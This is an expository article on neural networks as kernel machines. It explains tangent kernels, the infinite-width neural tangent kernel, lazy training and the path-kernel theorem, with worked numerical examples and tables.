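# Neural networks as kernel machines: the similarity by which trained networks extend what they have learned

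## Kernels, gradients and what it means to predict by similarity

A kernel machine is a learning method that keeps its training examples and predicts by scoring how similar a new case is to each of them, then adding up the scores, each multiplied by a weight fixed in training. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned by a procedure called gradient descent. The finished network keeps the parameters but not the training examples. Since 2018, however, several groups have proved theorems to the effect that a network trained by gradient descent also extends its training to new cases by similarity, and that this similarity comes from the network's own gradients. How much these theorems explain about the networks in actual use is still disputed.

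Kernel machines are older and better understood than neural networks. Quanta Magazine's 2021 article *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* traced the use of kernel machines in machine learning back to the 1960s. The best-known kind is the support vector machine, which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik developed at Bell Labs. It dominated the field until 2012, when a neural network named AlexNet won an image recognition competition. AlexNet did well on new images even though it had about 60 million parameters. By the usual statistical reasoning, a model with so many parameters should fit the quirks of its training data and do badly on anything new. Mikhail Belkin's group at the University of California, San Diego, found that kernel machines can also predict well without any special restraint on their complexity. So if neural networks are kernel machines in some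 useful sense, the mature theory of kernel machines might explain them.

### Kernels and kernel machines

A kernel is a function $K(x, x')$ that takes two inputs and returns a number, a score of how similar they are. It has to be symmetric, so that $K(x, x') = K(x', x)$, and it has to be positive semi-definite, which means that for any inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any numbers $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) \ge 0.$$

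Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) explain in *Kernel methods in machine learning* that the functions satisfying the second condition are exactly those that can be written as $K(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$. Here $\phi$, the feature map, turns each input into a list of numbers (possibly an infinitely long one), and the dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results. Any way of describing inputs by features therefore gives a kernel.

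The standard example is the Gaussian kernel, $K(x, x') = \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale $\sigma$. The bag-of-words kernel compares texts by taking the dot product of vectors that record the words in each text. It treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as identical because these vectors don't record word order. The Gaussian kernel, applied to images, ignores which pixels are neighbours. Hofmann and colleagues point out that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't change its value. Different kernels "correspond to different notions of similarity", as *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) puts it.

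A kernel machine uses such a score to make predictions:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i).$$

The $x_i$ are the training inputs, $x$ is the new case (the query), and training determines the constant $b$ and the weights $\alpha_i$. The definition requires that the weights not depend on the query, because otherwise almost any function could take this form.

With two training examples on a line, input 0 with label 1 and input 2 with label 3, we can predict the label at 0.5 using the Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ and setting $b = 0$. The query's similarity is 0.882 to the first example, which is nearer, and 0.325 to the second. If we crudely use each example's label as its weight, the prediction is $1 \times 0.882 + 3 \times 0.325 \approx 1.86$, which lies between the two labels.

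Some respectable methods are about as simple as this. One classifier that Hofmann and colleagues describe gives each positive example the weight $1/n_+$ and each negative example $-1/n_-$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the sizes of the two classes. Up to a constant, the classifier assigns a query to the class whose members are on average more similar to the query.

### Kernel regression and the smallest norm

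The crude rule has an obvious defect. At input 0, where the label is known to be 1, it returns $1 + 3 \times 0.135 \approx 1.41$, because the example at 2 is a little similar to the example at 0 and its label leaks in. Kernel regression chooses the weights so as to cancel the leaks:

$$f(x) = K(x, X)\, K(X, X)^{-1} y.$$

Here $X$ stands for all the training inputs and $y$ for their labels. $K(x, X)$ is the row of similarities between the query and each training input, and $K(X, X)$ is the table of similarities among the training inputs (the Gram matrix). Multiplying $y$ by the inverse of that table gives the weights, which in the example are 0.605 and 2.918. The prediction at 0.5 is now $0.605 \times 0.882 + 2.918 \times 0.325 \approx 1.48$, and the function passes through both training points exactly.

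So do infinitely many other functions. To see what distinguishes this one, some way of measuring the size of a function is needed, and the kernel supplies it. For a function $f = \sum_i \alpha_i K(\cdot, x_i)$, the squared norm under the kernel is

$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K(x_i, x_j).$$

Bernstein (2022), in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, proves a short inequality that makes the norm easier to picture. For any two inputs,

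$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\| \sqrt{K(x,x) + K(x',x') - 2K(x,x')}.$$

The square root is a distance between the two inputs. It is small when they are similar under the kernel, so a function with a small norm cannot give them very different outputs. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) accordingly treats the norm as a measure of a function's smoothness or complexity.

Among all the functions that fit the data, kernel regression returns the one of smallest norm. Bernstein's proof takes only a few lines. The norm comes from a dot product between functions, and this dot product has the convenient property that pairing any function $h$ with $K(\cdot, x_i)$ returns the value $h(x_i)$. Let $f$ be the kernel regression solution and $g$ any other function that fits the data. Their difference $h = g - f$ is zero at every training input, so $h$ is perpendicular to every $K(\cdot, x_i)$. But $f$ is a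 sum of exactly those functions, so $h$ is perpendicular to $f$ as well, and Pythagoras gives

$$\|g\|^2 = \|f\|^2 + \|h\|^2.$$

Whatever $g$ does differently away from the data adds to its norm and does nothing for the fit.

(Noisy labels call for a looser version, in which the method trades some accuracy on the training data for a smaller norm. The solution is still a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training examples, by a result called the representer theorem.)

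"Smallest" means smallest under the chosen kernel, and a different kernel would have given a different function. For example, we can keep the two training examples and replace the Gaussian kernel with $K(x, x') = 1 + xx'$, whose features are the constant 1 and the input itself. Kernel regression then gives both examples the weight 0.5, and the result is the straight line $f(x) = 1 + x$.

| Query | Gaussian kernel | Kernel $1 + xx'$ |
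|---|---|---|
| 0 (training input) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 2 |
| 2 (training input) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 11 |

Both functions fit the data perfectly. They also nearly agree between the training points, so tests there might not reveal which kernel was used. At an input of 10, however, one has fallen to zero because no training example is similar to that input, while the other continues the trend and gives 11. The two training examples are not enough to tell which is right, so choosing a kernel means choosing how to predict unseen cases.

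### Gradient descent and the tangent kernel

The designer of a kernel machine picks its similarity, or at least a family of similarities to search. A neural network also has a similarity, though nobody picks it, and following a single step of training helps show how it arises.

Write $f_w(x)$ for the output of a model with parameters $w$, and take the output to be a single number. The gradient $\nabla_w f_w(x)$ is the list of sensitivities of that output, one entry per parameter, each recording how fast the output at $x$ changes as that parameter changes. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, and for one example the usual choice in regression is the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f_w(x_i) - y_i)^2$. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, again and again:

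$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, \nabla_w L(w).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. As the steps shrink towards zero, the path of the parameters approaches a smooth curve that obeys $dw/dt = -\nabla_w L(w)$. Theorists like this limit, called gradient flow, because it turns approximate statements about steps into exact ones about rates. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) argues that gradient flow is generally a good approximation in practice, because learning rates have to be quite small, such as 0.001, to keep training from diverging. He leaves open what happens at larger learning rates.

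Suppose the model takes one step on one example $x_i$. How does its output change at another input $x$? Let $r_i = f_w(x_i) - y_i$ be the residual, the gap between the current output and the label.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared loss is $r_i \nabla_w f_w(x_i)$, so the step changes the parameters by $\Delta w = -\eta\, r_i \nabla_w f_w(x_i)$.
2. A small change in the parameters changes the output at $x$ by approximately $\nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \Delta w$.
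3. Putting the first line into the second gives

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, r_i\, K_w(x, x_i), \qquad K_w(x, x') = \nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_w(x').$$

The function $K_w$ is the tangent kernel. It is a kernel because it is a dot product of feature vectors. The features of an input are the derivatives of the network's output at that input with respect to each parameter. Two inputs are similar when the same parameter changes push both outputs the same way. If the output at $x_i$ is too low, a training step on $x_i$ raises it, and also raises the output at $x$ in proportion to the similarity. If the similarity is zero, the output at $x$ does not change (to first order), and if it is negative, the output at $x$ falls.

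The approximation in the second line neglects terms of the order of $\|\Delta w\|^2$, as *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) spells out in the corresponding derivation for classifiers. Under gradient flow these terms vanish, and training on all the examples at once gives an exact equation, which Domingos obtains from the chain rule:

$$\frac{d f_w(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, K_w(x, x_i).$$

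At every instant, then, the output at the query changes by a sum over the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the query. The same is true for losses other than the squared loss if the residual is replaced with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls the error factor. It is also true for any model whose output is a differentiable function of its parameters, not only neural networks.

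The linear model $f_w(x) = w \cdot x$ is simple enough to work out by hand. The gradient of $w \cdot x$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the tangent kernel is $x \cdot x'$, the ordinary dot product of the inputs. Suppose the only training example is $x_1 = (1, 2)$ with label 5, the initial weights are $w = (0, 0)$, and $\eta = 0.1$. The residual is $-5$, and the first step moves $w$ to $(0.5, 1)$, which raises the output at $x_1$ from 0 to 2.5. The dot product of $(1, 0)$ with $x_1$ is 1, so the rule gives a rise of $0.1 \times 5 \times 1 = 0.5$ there, which matches the output computed from the new parameters. The dot product of $(2, -1)$ with $x_1$ is zero, so the output there does not change.

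Each further step halves the residual, and $w$ converges to $(1, 2)$. Plenty of other parameters fit the example, $(5, 0)$ among them, but $(1, 2)$ is the shortest vector that does, and it is also the answer that kernel regression gives with the dot product as kernel. This is no accident of the numbers. Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, give a formula for the output of a kernel model after $t$ steps of gradient descent from zero. Without a penalty on the norm it reads

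$$f_t(x) = K(x, X)\, K(X, X)^{-1} \left( I - (I - \eta K(X, X))^t \right) y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\eta$ is small enough, the power of $t$ dies away and kernel regression remains. Gradient descent with a fixed kernel thus ends at the smallest-norm fit, although nobody asked it to keep the norm small.

All of this depends on the kernel staying fixed, which it does in the linear model because $x \cdot x'$ contains no parameters. A network's tangent kernel usually does depend on the parameters, so it can change during training. For example, $f(x) = a \max(0, bx)$ is about the smallest network that is not linear, with two parameters that both start at 1. Its tangent kernel between inputs 1 and 2 is 4, and between 1 and $-1$ it is 0, because small changes to $a$ and $b$ do not affect the output at $-1$. If we train for one step on input 1 with label 3, again with $\eta = 0.1$,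 the rule predicts that the output at 2 will rise by 0.8. It actually rises by 0.88, from 2 to 2.88, because the step is not infinitely small. The step also moves both parameters from 1 to 1.2, which raises the tangent kernel between 1 and 2 from 4 to 5.76. If $b$ had started at $-1$ instead, the kernel between 1 and 2 would have been 0 and the step would have left the network unchanged.

The similarity therefore depends on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and its training so far. The one-step rule doesn't tell us which similarity a network uses to extend its training as a whole, or where that similarity comes from. One possibility is that the architecture and starting parameters fix it before training, as happens in the limit of infinitely wide networks. It could also be defined as the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over the whole of training. Or the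 important part may be how training changes the kernel, in which case the data help determine which inputs count as similar. These answers can lead to the same predictions on every training example but different ones far from the data, as the two kernels in the table did at 10.

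## The view that very wide networks use a fixed similarity

If a network's architecture and starting parameters fix its similarity before training begins, the theory of fixed kernels applies to it directly. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this happens in the limit of infinite width. Width is the number of units in each hidden layer, the layers between input and output. The parameters start at random values, so two networks of ordinary size begin with somewhat different tangent kernels, and each kernel then changes during training. As the width grows, the starting kernel approaches one particular function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and its change during training shrinks toward zero. The NTK depends only on the network's depth, the nonlinear function inside its units and the variance of the starting parameters.

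This is the most definite of the results that connect networks with kernel machines. Anyone who knows a very wide network's architecture and training data can calculate the trained network's predictions without training it.

### Why the kernel stops changing

A network has to change its parameters in order to learn, and its tangent kernel depends on those parameters, so it's not obvious how the kernel could stay put. The explanation is that in a wide network each parameter needs to move only a little. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, whose input is a single number:

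$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0, b_j x).$$

The function $\max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With $m = 1$ this is the two-parameter network of the previous section. Let every $b_j$ start at 1, and let half of the $a_j$ start at 1 and the other half at $-1$, so that the two halves cancel and the output starts at zero.

Because of the factor in front, the derivative of the output with respect to any one parameter is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The tangent kernel is a sum of products of two such derivatives. Each product is of order $1/m$ and the number of products is proportional to $m$, so the width cancels. The kernel between inputs 1 and 2 is 4 for any number of units, as it was with one.

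We now train for one step on input 1 with label 1 and $\eta = 0.1$. The residual is $-1$. Each $a_j$ rises by $0.1/\sqrt{m}$, and each $b_j$ rises by the same amount if its $a_j$ is positive or falls by that amount if its $a_j$ is negative. Each unit's contribution to the output rises by $0.2/m$, so the $m$ units together raise the output by 0.2.

| Hidden units | Change in each parameter | Output at 1 after the step | Kernel between 1 and 2 after the step |
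|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.0004 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 4.000004 |

Before training, the units' contributions to the output have both signs and cancel. Training changes all of these contributions in the same direction, so a great many tiny changes add up to the required change in the output. But the kernel is in effect an average over the units, so it barely changes when each unit barely changes.

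With random starting parameters the cancellation is less tidy, but the orders of magnitude survive. ReLU units bring one complication, which is that their derivative jumps when $b_j \cdot x$ changes sign. Only units for which $b_j \cdot x$ starts within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of zero can switch in this way, and they make up a fraction of roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the whole. (Jacot and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming a smooth nonlinearity, though they doubt that the assumption is necessary.)

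A proof also has to exclude a runaway, in which small changes to the parameters make later changes larger. Jacot and colleagues track a quantity $A(t)$ that combines the size of a unit's activation and outgoing weights with the distance they have moved since the start. They show that it can grow no faster than $A(t)$ itself times the size of the residuals times $C/\sqrt{m}$, where $C$ is a constant. It follows that

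$$A(t) \le A(0) \exp\left( \frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} \int_0^t \|r(s)\|\, ds \right).$$

Under the squared loss, the residuals only shrink, so the integral stays bounded over any fixed training time and the exponent goes to zero as the width grows. The argument then proceeds one layer at a time, from the lowest layer up.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, describe the same limit from the side of the parameters. If the gradients stay at their starting values, then

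$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x) \cdot (w - w_0),$$

where $w_0$ stands for the starting parameters. This is a linear model whose features are the starting gradients. It is linear in the parameters, while its dependence on the input $x$ can be as complicated as the network's. For the squared loss and a small enough learning rate, they prove that the gap between the network and this linear model, at any time in training, is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ or less.

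A linear model trained by gradient descent ends at kernel regression, as the previous section showed for a start at zero. A network usually starts as some random function $f_0$ instead, and the full answer is

$$f_\infty(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)^{-1} y + \left[ f_0(x) - K(x, X) K(X, X)^{-1} f_0(X) \right].$$

The part before the bracket is kernel regression with the NTK. The bracket is what remains of the random starting function, and it is zero at every training input. It averages to zero over many random starts, and it disappears if two halves of the network cancel at the start, as above.

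The limit also explains how gradient descent can avoid getting stuck, a long-standing puzzle because the loss depends on a network's parameters in a complicated way. The squared loss is a simple bowl-shaped function of the outputs, and under a fixed kernel, training moves the outputs downhill. They reach the minimum if the kernel is positive definite on the data, meaning that the sum in the definition of a kernel is zero only when all the coefficients are. Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel is positive definite for their networks, which have biases (constants added inside each unit), when the inputs all have the same length and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial.

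### The similarity of a two-layer ReLU network

In simple cases the NTK has an explicit formula. Let the inputs be vectors, let each $b_j$ be a vector too, draw all the parameters from a standard normal distribution, and put $\sqrt{2/m}$ in front of the sum. (The extra 2 doubles the kernel and does not affect the predictions of kernel regression.) For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, with $u = \cos\theta$, Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give

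$$k(\theta) = \frac{u(\pi - \theta)}{\pi} + \frac{u(\pi - \theta) + \sin\theta}{\pi}.$$

The term before the plus sign comes from the derivatives with respect to the $b_j$, and the rest from the derivatives with respect to the $a_j$. A derivation in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) shows the geometric meaning of the factor $\pi - \theta$. A unit is active on an input when its vector $b_j$ lies within 90° of that input. In the plane that contains both inputs, the direction of $b_j$ is uniformly random, and the directions within 90° of both inputs fill an arc of $\pi - \theta$ out of $2\pi$. So a share $(\pi - \theta)/2\pi$ of the units is active on both inputs, and only those units carry over to one input what the network learns about the other.

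| Angle between the inputs | Kernel |
|---|---|
| 0° | 2 |
| 30° | 1.60 |
| 60° | 0.94 |
| 90° | 0.32 |
| 120° | −0.06 |
| 150° | −0.13 |
| 180° | 0 |

The similarity falls smoothly as the angle between two inputs grows, drops slightly below zero beyond about 113°, and returns to zero for opposite inputs, which share no active units. For inputs of other lengths, the similarity is this value times both lengths.

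Suppose a very wide network of this kind trains on two points of the unit circle, with label $+1$ at 0° and label $-1$ at 90°. Each point has similarity 2 to itself and $1/\pi \approx 0.318$ to the other. By symmetry the two weights have the same size $\alpha$ and opposite signs, and fitting the label at 0° requires

$$2\alpha - 0.318\alpha = 1,$$

so $\alpha \approx 0.595$. A query at 30° has similarity 1.60 to the positive example and 0.94 to the negative one, 60° away. The prediction is $0.595 \times (1.602 - 0.942) \approx +0.39$. At 45° the two examples balance and the prediction is zero.

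This prediction assumes that the output starts at zero, or averages over random starts. Jacot and colleagues tested the general version by training deeper networks, of width 50 and width 1,000, on four points on the unit circle, with ten random starts for each width. The mean and spread of the trained functions were both close to what the formula predicts, even at width 50.

The NTK of a deeper network can be computed layer by layer. Each added layer multiplies the old kernel by a factor for the units that both inputs activate, and adds a term for the new outgoing weights. Depth makes different inputs more similar. As a fraction of its value for identical inputs, the similarity rises from 0.16 to 0.23 at 90° and from 0 to 0.11 at 180° when a second hidden layer of ReLU units is added. Earlier work concluded that as the number of layers grows, the solution stops depending on the data, which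 would make the theory useless for very deep networks. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud (2025) disputes both that conclusion and the idea that nothing happens inside a wide network. In his experiments, the changes in single hidden units shrink toward zero as the network gets wider, but their combined size does not.

### Which patterns a wide network learns first

Under a fixed kernel, the residuals on the training set obey $dr/dt = -K(X, X)\, r$. An eigenvector of the table $K(X, X)$ is a pattern of residuals that multiplication by the table only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue. Residuals with that pattern keep it during training and shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Any set of residuals is a sum of such patterns, and the parts with larger eigenvalues shrink faster.

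Two training points 10° apart have a similarity of 1.915 to each other and 2 to themselves. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, the residual has eigenvalue $2 + 1.915 = 3.915$. If one is too low and the other too high by the same amount, the eigenvalue is $2 - 1.915 = 0.085$. The network can therefore learn to separate inputs that are very similar under its kernel, but it needs about 46 times as long to give these two points opposite labels as to give them the same label.

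For inputs spread evenly around the whole circle, the patterns are waves. The formula for $k(\theta)$ gives eigenvalues of about 0.61 for a constant, 0.50 for a wave with one cycle per turn, 0.16 for two cycles and 0.017 for four. A wave with four cycles therefore takes about 29 times as long to learn as a wave with one. Bietti and Mairal prove more generally that, for inputs of length 1 with $p$ coordinates, the nonzero eigenvalues at high frequencies fall in proportion to the frequency raised to the power $-p$. On the circle, where $p = 2$, learning time should then grow roughly as the square of the frequency.

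Real networks come close to this. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports how long several networks took to fit waves on a circle to within 5%. For a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units, the time grew as the frequency to the power 2.15, or 1.94 when the network had biases. The exponent was also 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers of 256 units, and 2.11 for a deep residual network, whose layers each add to the output of the layer before. So these networks learn lower frequencies faster, even at widths where the limit should not be exact.

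The kernel also explains why networks without biases fail to learn waves with three, five, seven or any larger odd number of cycles. The eigenvalue for these waves is exactly zero. Because $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$, $f(x) - f(-x)$ is always a linear function of $x$ in such a network, which isn't true of a wave with three cycles. In the experiment on waves, training on odd frequencies had made no real progress after 1,800 iterations. Adding a bias fixes this because it makes every eigenvalue positive, as *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves.

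Training the lower layer affects the relative learning times of different frequencies, even though the kernel is fixed. If only the $a_j$ train, the kernel is just the part of $k(\theta)$ after the plus sign, and its eigenvalues fall faster with frequency, by two more powers. The wave with four cycles then takes about 139 times as long to learn as the wave with one cycle, compared with 29 times when both layers train.

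The patterns are harder to picture on natural data. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading ones for 512 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, using a network of width 10,000. The largest eigenvalue was 0.0457, and its pattern was almost constant across the images. The next two eigenvalues were 0.00108 and 0.00078. Such a network therefore gets the overall level of its outputs right about 42 times faster than it learns the broadest distinction between digits.

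In general, then, training favors patterns that vary slowly across inputs that are similar under the kernel. Jacot and colleagues give this as a reason for early stopping, the practice of ending training before the fit is perfect, because noise in the labels tends to lie along directions with small eigenvalues. The same preference does harm when the true pattern also lies along those directions. With a fixed kernel, early stopping discards a rule that depends on fine differences between similar inputs, just as it discards noise.

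### Laziness without width

The argument so far uses a large number of units only to keep the parameters from moving far. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a simple change of scale has the same effect on almost any differentiable model. If the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number $s$, the original output needs to change only $1/s$ as much to raise the scaled output by a given amount. The parameters therefore move only about $1/s$ as far, and the gradients stay close to their starting values. They called this lazy training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) compares it to linear response in physics, where a system reacts in proportion to a small push.

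Even the two-parameter network $a \max(0, bx)$, which is as narrow as a network can be, becomes lazy in this way. Suppose both parameters start at 1, the starting output is subtracted so that the model begins at zero, and the network trains on input 1 until its output there has risen by 2. Without output scaling, the product $ab$ grows from 1 to 3, and the kernel between inputs 1 and 2 grows from 4 to 12. With the output scaled by $s = 100$, $ab$ only has to reach 1.02, and the kernel, apart from the constant factor $s^2$, grows from 4 to 4.08.

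Chizat and colleagues give a criterion for the squared loss. Training is lazy when

$$\|f_{w_0} - y\| \, \frac{\|D^2 f_{w_0}\|}{\|D f_{w_0}\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Roughly, the distance the outputs have to travel must be small compared with the distance over which the gradients change. Multiplying the model by $s$ multiplies both derivatives by $s$, and because the first derivative enters squared, the left side falls as $1/s$. Larger starting weights work too, provided the output still starts near zero. In a ReLU network without biases and with $q$ layers of weights, multiplying every starting weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^q$.

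The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ is a choice, and a different factor leads to a different limit. Suppose the network in the first table had $1/m$ in front of its sum, with the learning rate multiplied by $m$ so that the output still rises by 0.2 in one step. Each parameter would then move by 0.1 and the kernel would grow by 1% in that step, whatever the width. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls this alternative the feature learning regime, or mean-field limit. Width alone therefore does not determine whether the kernel stays fixed, since the kernel can change in an infinitely wide network and can be nearly fixed in a narrow one.

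Chizat and colleagues also asked whether lazy training is any good. In one experiment a two-layer network learned to imitate a smaller network with three hidden units, on inputs with 100 coordinates. As the width grew, the test error stayed near zero under the $1/m$ factor, while under $1/\sqrt{m}$ the network generalised poorly. They then turned to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained VGG-11, a common image network, with output scales from 1 up to 10 million. Accuracy dropped as the scale grew and then levelled off. Widened versions gave these results:

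| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | Lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet | Lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gap is large, but some of it reflects unfinished training. The lazy networks didn't fit even their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to poor conditioning, meaning eigenvalues so unequal that part of the pattern takes impractically long to learn. Other methods with fixed features did much better on the same images, with one reaching 84.2%. A lazy network designed to avoid the conditioning problem reached 77.4% without the usual addition of altered copies to the training set. These figures are still below those for ordinary training. The usual explanation is that a fixed kernel rules out feature learning, a criticism that *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial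 Intelligence* (2026) makes in its account of the NTK.

### Where ordinary training departs from the limit

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that the limit describes networks of usable size. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers and various widths on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the tangent kernel fell roughly as one over the width, faster than the theorem guarantees. They also trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels (the counterpart of units in an image network) on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its outputs, loss and accuracy stayed close to those of its linear approximation throughout training.

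This does not contradict the results of Chizat and colleagues, who accept that sufficiently wide networks become lazy but deny that networks that perform well are close to that point. Lee and colleagues used very wide layers and small learning rates, conditions in which the approximation should work. They found that the error grows with the amount of training data and shrinks with width, so a width that is enough for 128 images may be too small for a million. They also found that the match can become much worse late in training under the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, because some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target.

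Proofs require far wider networks than experiments do. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) calculates that, on small test problems, one complete theorem about lazy training requires a width of $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ units, too many to build in practice. But this condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Lee and colleagues saw good agreement at a width of 2,048, so the required width reflects the looseness of the proof more than the behaviour of networks.

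The difference in scaling matters more. Ordinary code does not multiply the sums by $1/\sqrt{m}$ but uses smaller starting weights instead. This gives the same starting functions but larger gradients. Lee and colleagues show that the linear approximation still holds under this convention, with a learning rate smaller by a factor of the width. For example, Jacot and colleagues compare their learning rate of 1.0 to a rate of 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100. If an ordinary network is widened and its learning rate stays the same, the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

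*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* finds that the leading corrections to the infinite-width predictions grow in proportion to the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio is about 0.0004 for three layers of 8,192 units and 0.1 for 100 layers of 1,000 units. The corrections include the change in the kernel during training, which does not occur at infinite width. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) calculated the first-order corrections to the statistics of the kernel and found that they matched randomly sampled networks from a width of about 20 upwards. Moderate departures from the limit can therefore be calculated, at least when the ratio of depth to width is small.

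Step size is the remaining condition. With a fixed kernel, one step of gradient descent multiplies the residual along each eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Lee and colleagues prove their result for learning rates below

$$\eta_{\text{critical}} = \frac{2}{\lambda_{\min} + \lambda_{\max}},$$

where the two eigenvalues are the smallest and the largest on the training data. In the example with labels at 0° and 90° the eigenvalues are 1.68 and 2.32, so the threshold is 0.5. Above about 0.86, which is 2 divided by the larger eigenvalue, a residual along that eigenvector would grow with every step and the linear model would diverge. The theorem doesn't cover a real network trained with steps that large, whose kernel is free to change as it goes, and Lee and colleagues list large learning rates among the cases that still need a theory.

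## The view that every gradient-trained model is a kernel machine

Domingos drops the requirement that the kernel stay fixed. He adds up the tangent kernel over the whole of training, however much it changes along the way, and calls the total the path kernel:

$$K^{\text{path}}(x, x') = \int_0^T \nabla_w f_{w(t)}(x) \cdot \nabla_w f_{w(t)}(x')\, dt.$$

Here $w(t)$ stands for the parameters at time $t$, and training ends at time $T$. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if, on the whole, the same parameter changes moved both outputs in the same direction during training. A sum of kernels is also a kernel, so the path kernel meets the definition.

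His 2020 theorem concerns any model whose output is a differentiable function of its parameters. If gradient descent trains the model on a differentiable loss, then in the limit of infinitely small steps its final output is

$$f_T(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i K^{\text{path}}(x, x_i).$$

The term $b$ is the untrained model's output at the query $x$. Under the squared loss, $a_i$ is the label of $x_i$ minus the model's output there, averaged over training with each moment weighted by the tangent kernel between $x$ and $x_i$ at that moment. This weighting makes $a_i$ depend on the query, which by definition a kernel machine's coefficients cannot do. Domingos acknowledges the difference, though in the slides of a talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he adds that the query enters "only through kernels".

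### The proof, line by line

The proof follows the output at one query $x$ while the parameters move. Write $r_i(t)$ for the residual on example $i$ at time $t$.

1. **Chain rule.** The output at $x$ changes only because the parameters do, at the rate $\nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot dw/dt$.
2. **Gradient flow.** Since $dw/dt = -\nabla_w L$, this rate equals $-\nabla_w f_w(x) \cdot \nabla_w L$.
3. **Sum over examples.** The loss has one term per training example, and splitting its gradient accordingly gives the equation from the first section:
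$$\frac{d f_w(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i} r_i(t)\, K_{w(t)}(x, x_i).$$
4. **Integration over training.** Adding up the changes from time 0 to time $T$ gives
$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_{i} \int_0^T r_i(t)\, K_{w(t)}(x, x_i)\, dt.$$
5. **Multiplication and division by the path kernel.** This brings the result into the form of the theorem, with
$$a_i = -\frac{\int_0^T r_i(t)\, K_{w(t)}(x, x_i)\, dt}{\int_0^T K_{w(t)}(x, x_i)\, dt}.$$

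The fifth line only rearranges the fourth. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, recommend stopping at the fourth, which they find easier to interpret. In that line, each example's influence is its residual times its similarity to the query, accumulated over training. Courtois et al. also point out that the third line already shows the output's rate of change to be an exact kernel machine at every moment.

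We can work this out for the two-parameter network $f(x) = a \max(0, bx)$, with both parameters starting at 1, trained on input 1 with label 3 until its output there reaches 2.9. By symmetry, $a$ and $b$ stay equal. The tangent kernel between input 1 and itself is $a^2 + b^2$, which grows from 2 to 5.8, and its integral over training is $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$. The output rose by 1.9, so the weight is $1.9 / 3.00 \approx 0.63$. For a query at input 2, the path kernel is twice as large, and the formula gives $2 + 0.634 \times 5.99 \approx 5.8$. This matches the trained network's output at 2, which is twice its output at 1. At input $-1$ the path kernel is zero, so the fifth line would divide by zero, while the fourth correctly gives no change.

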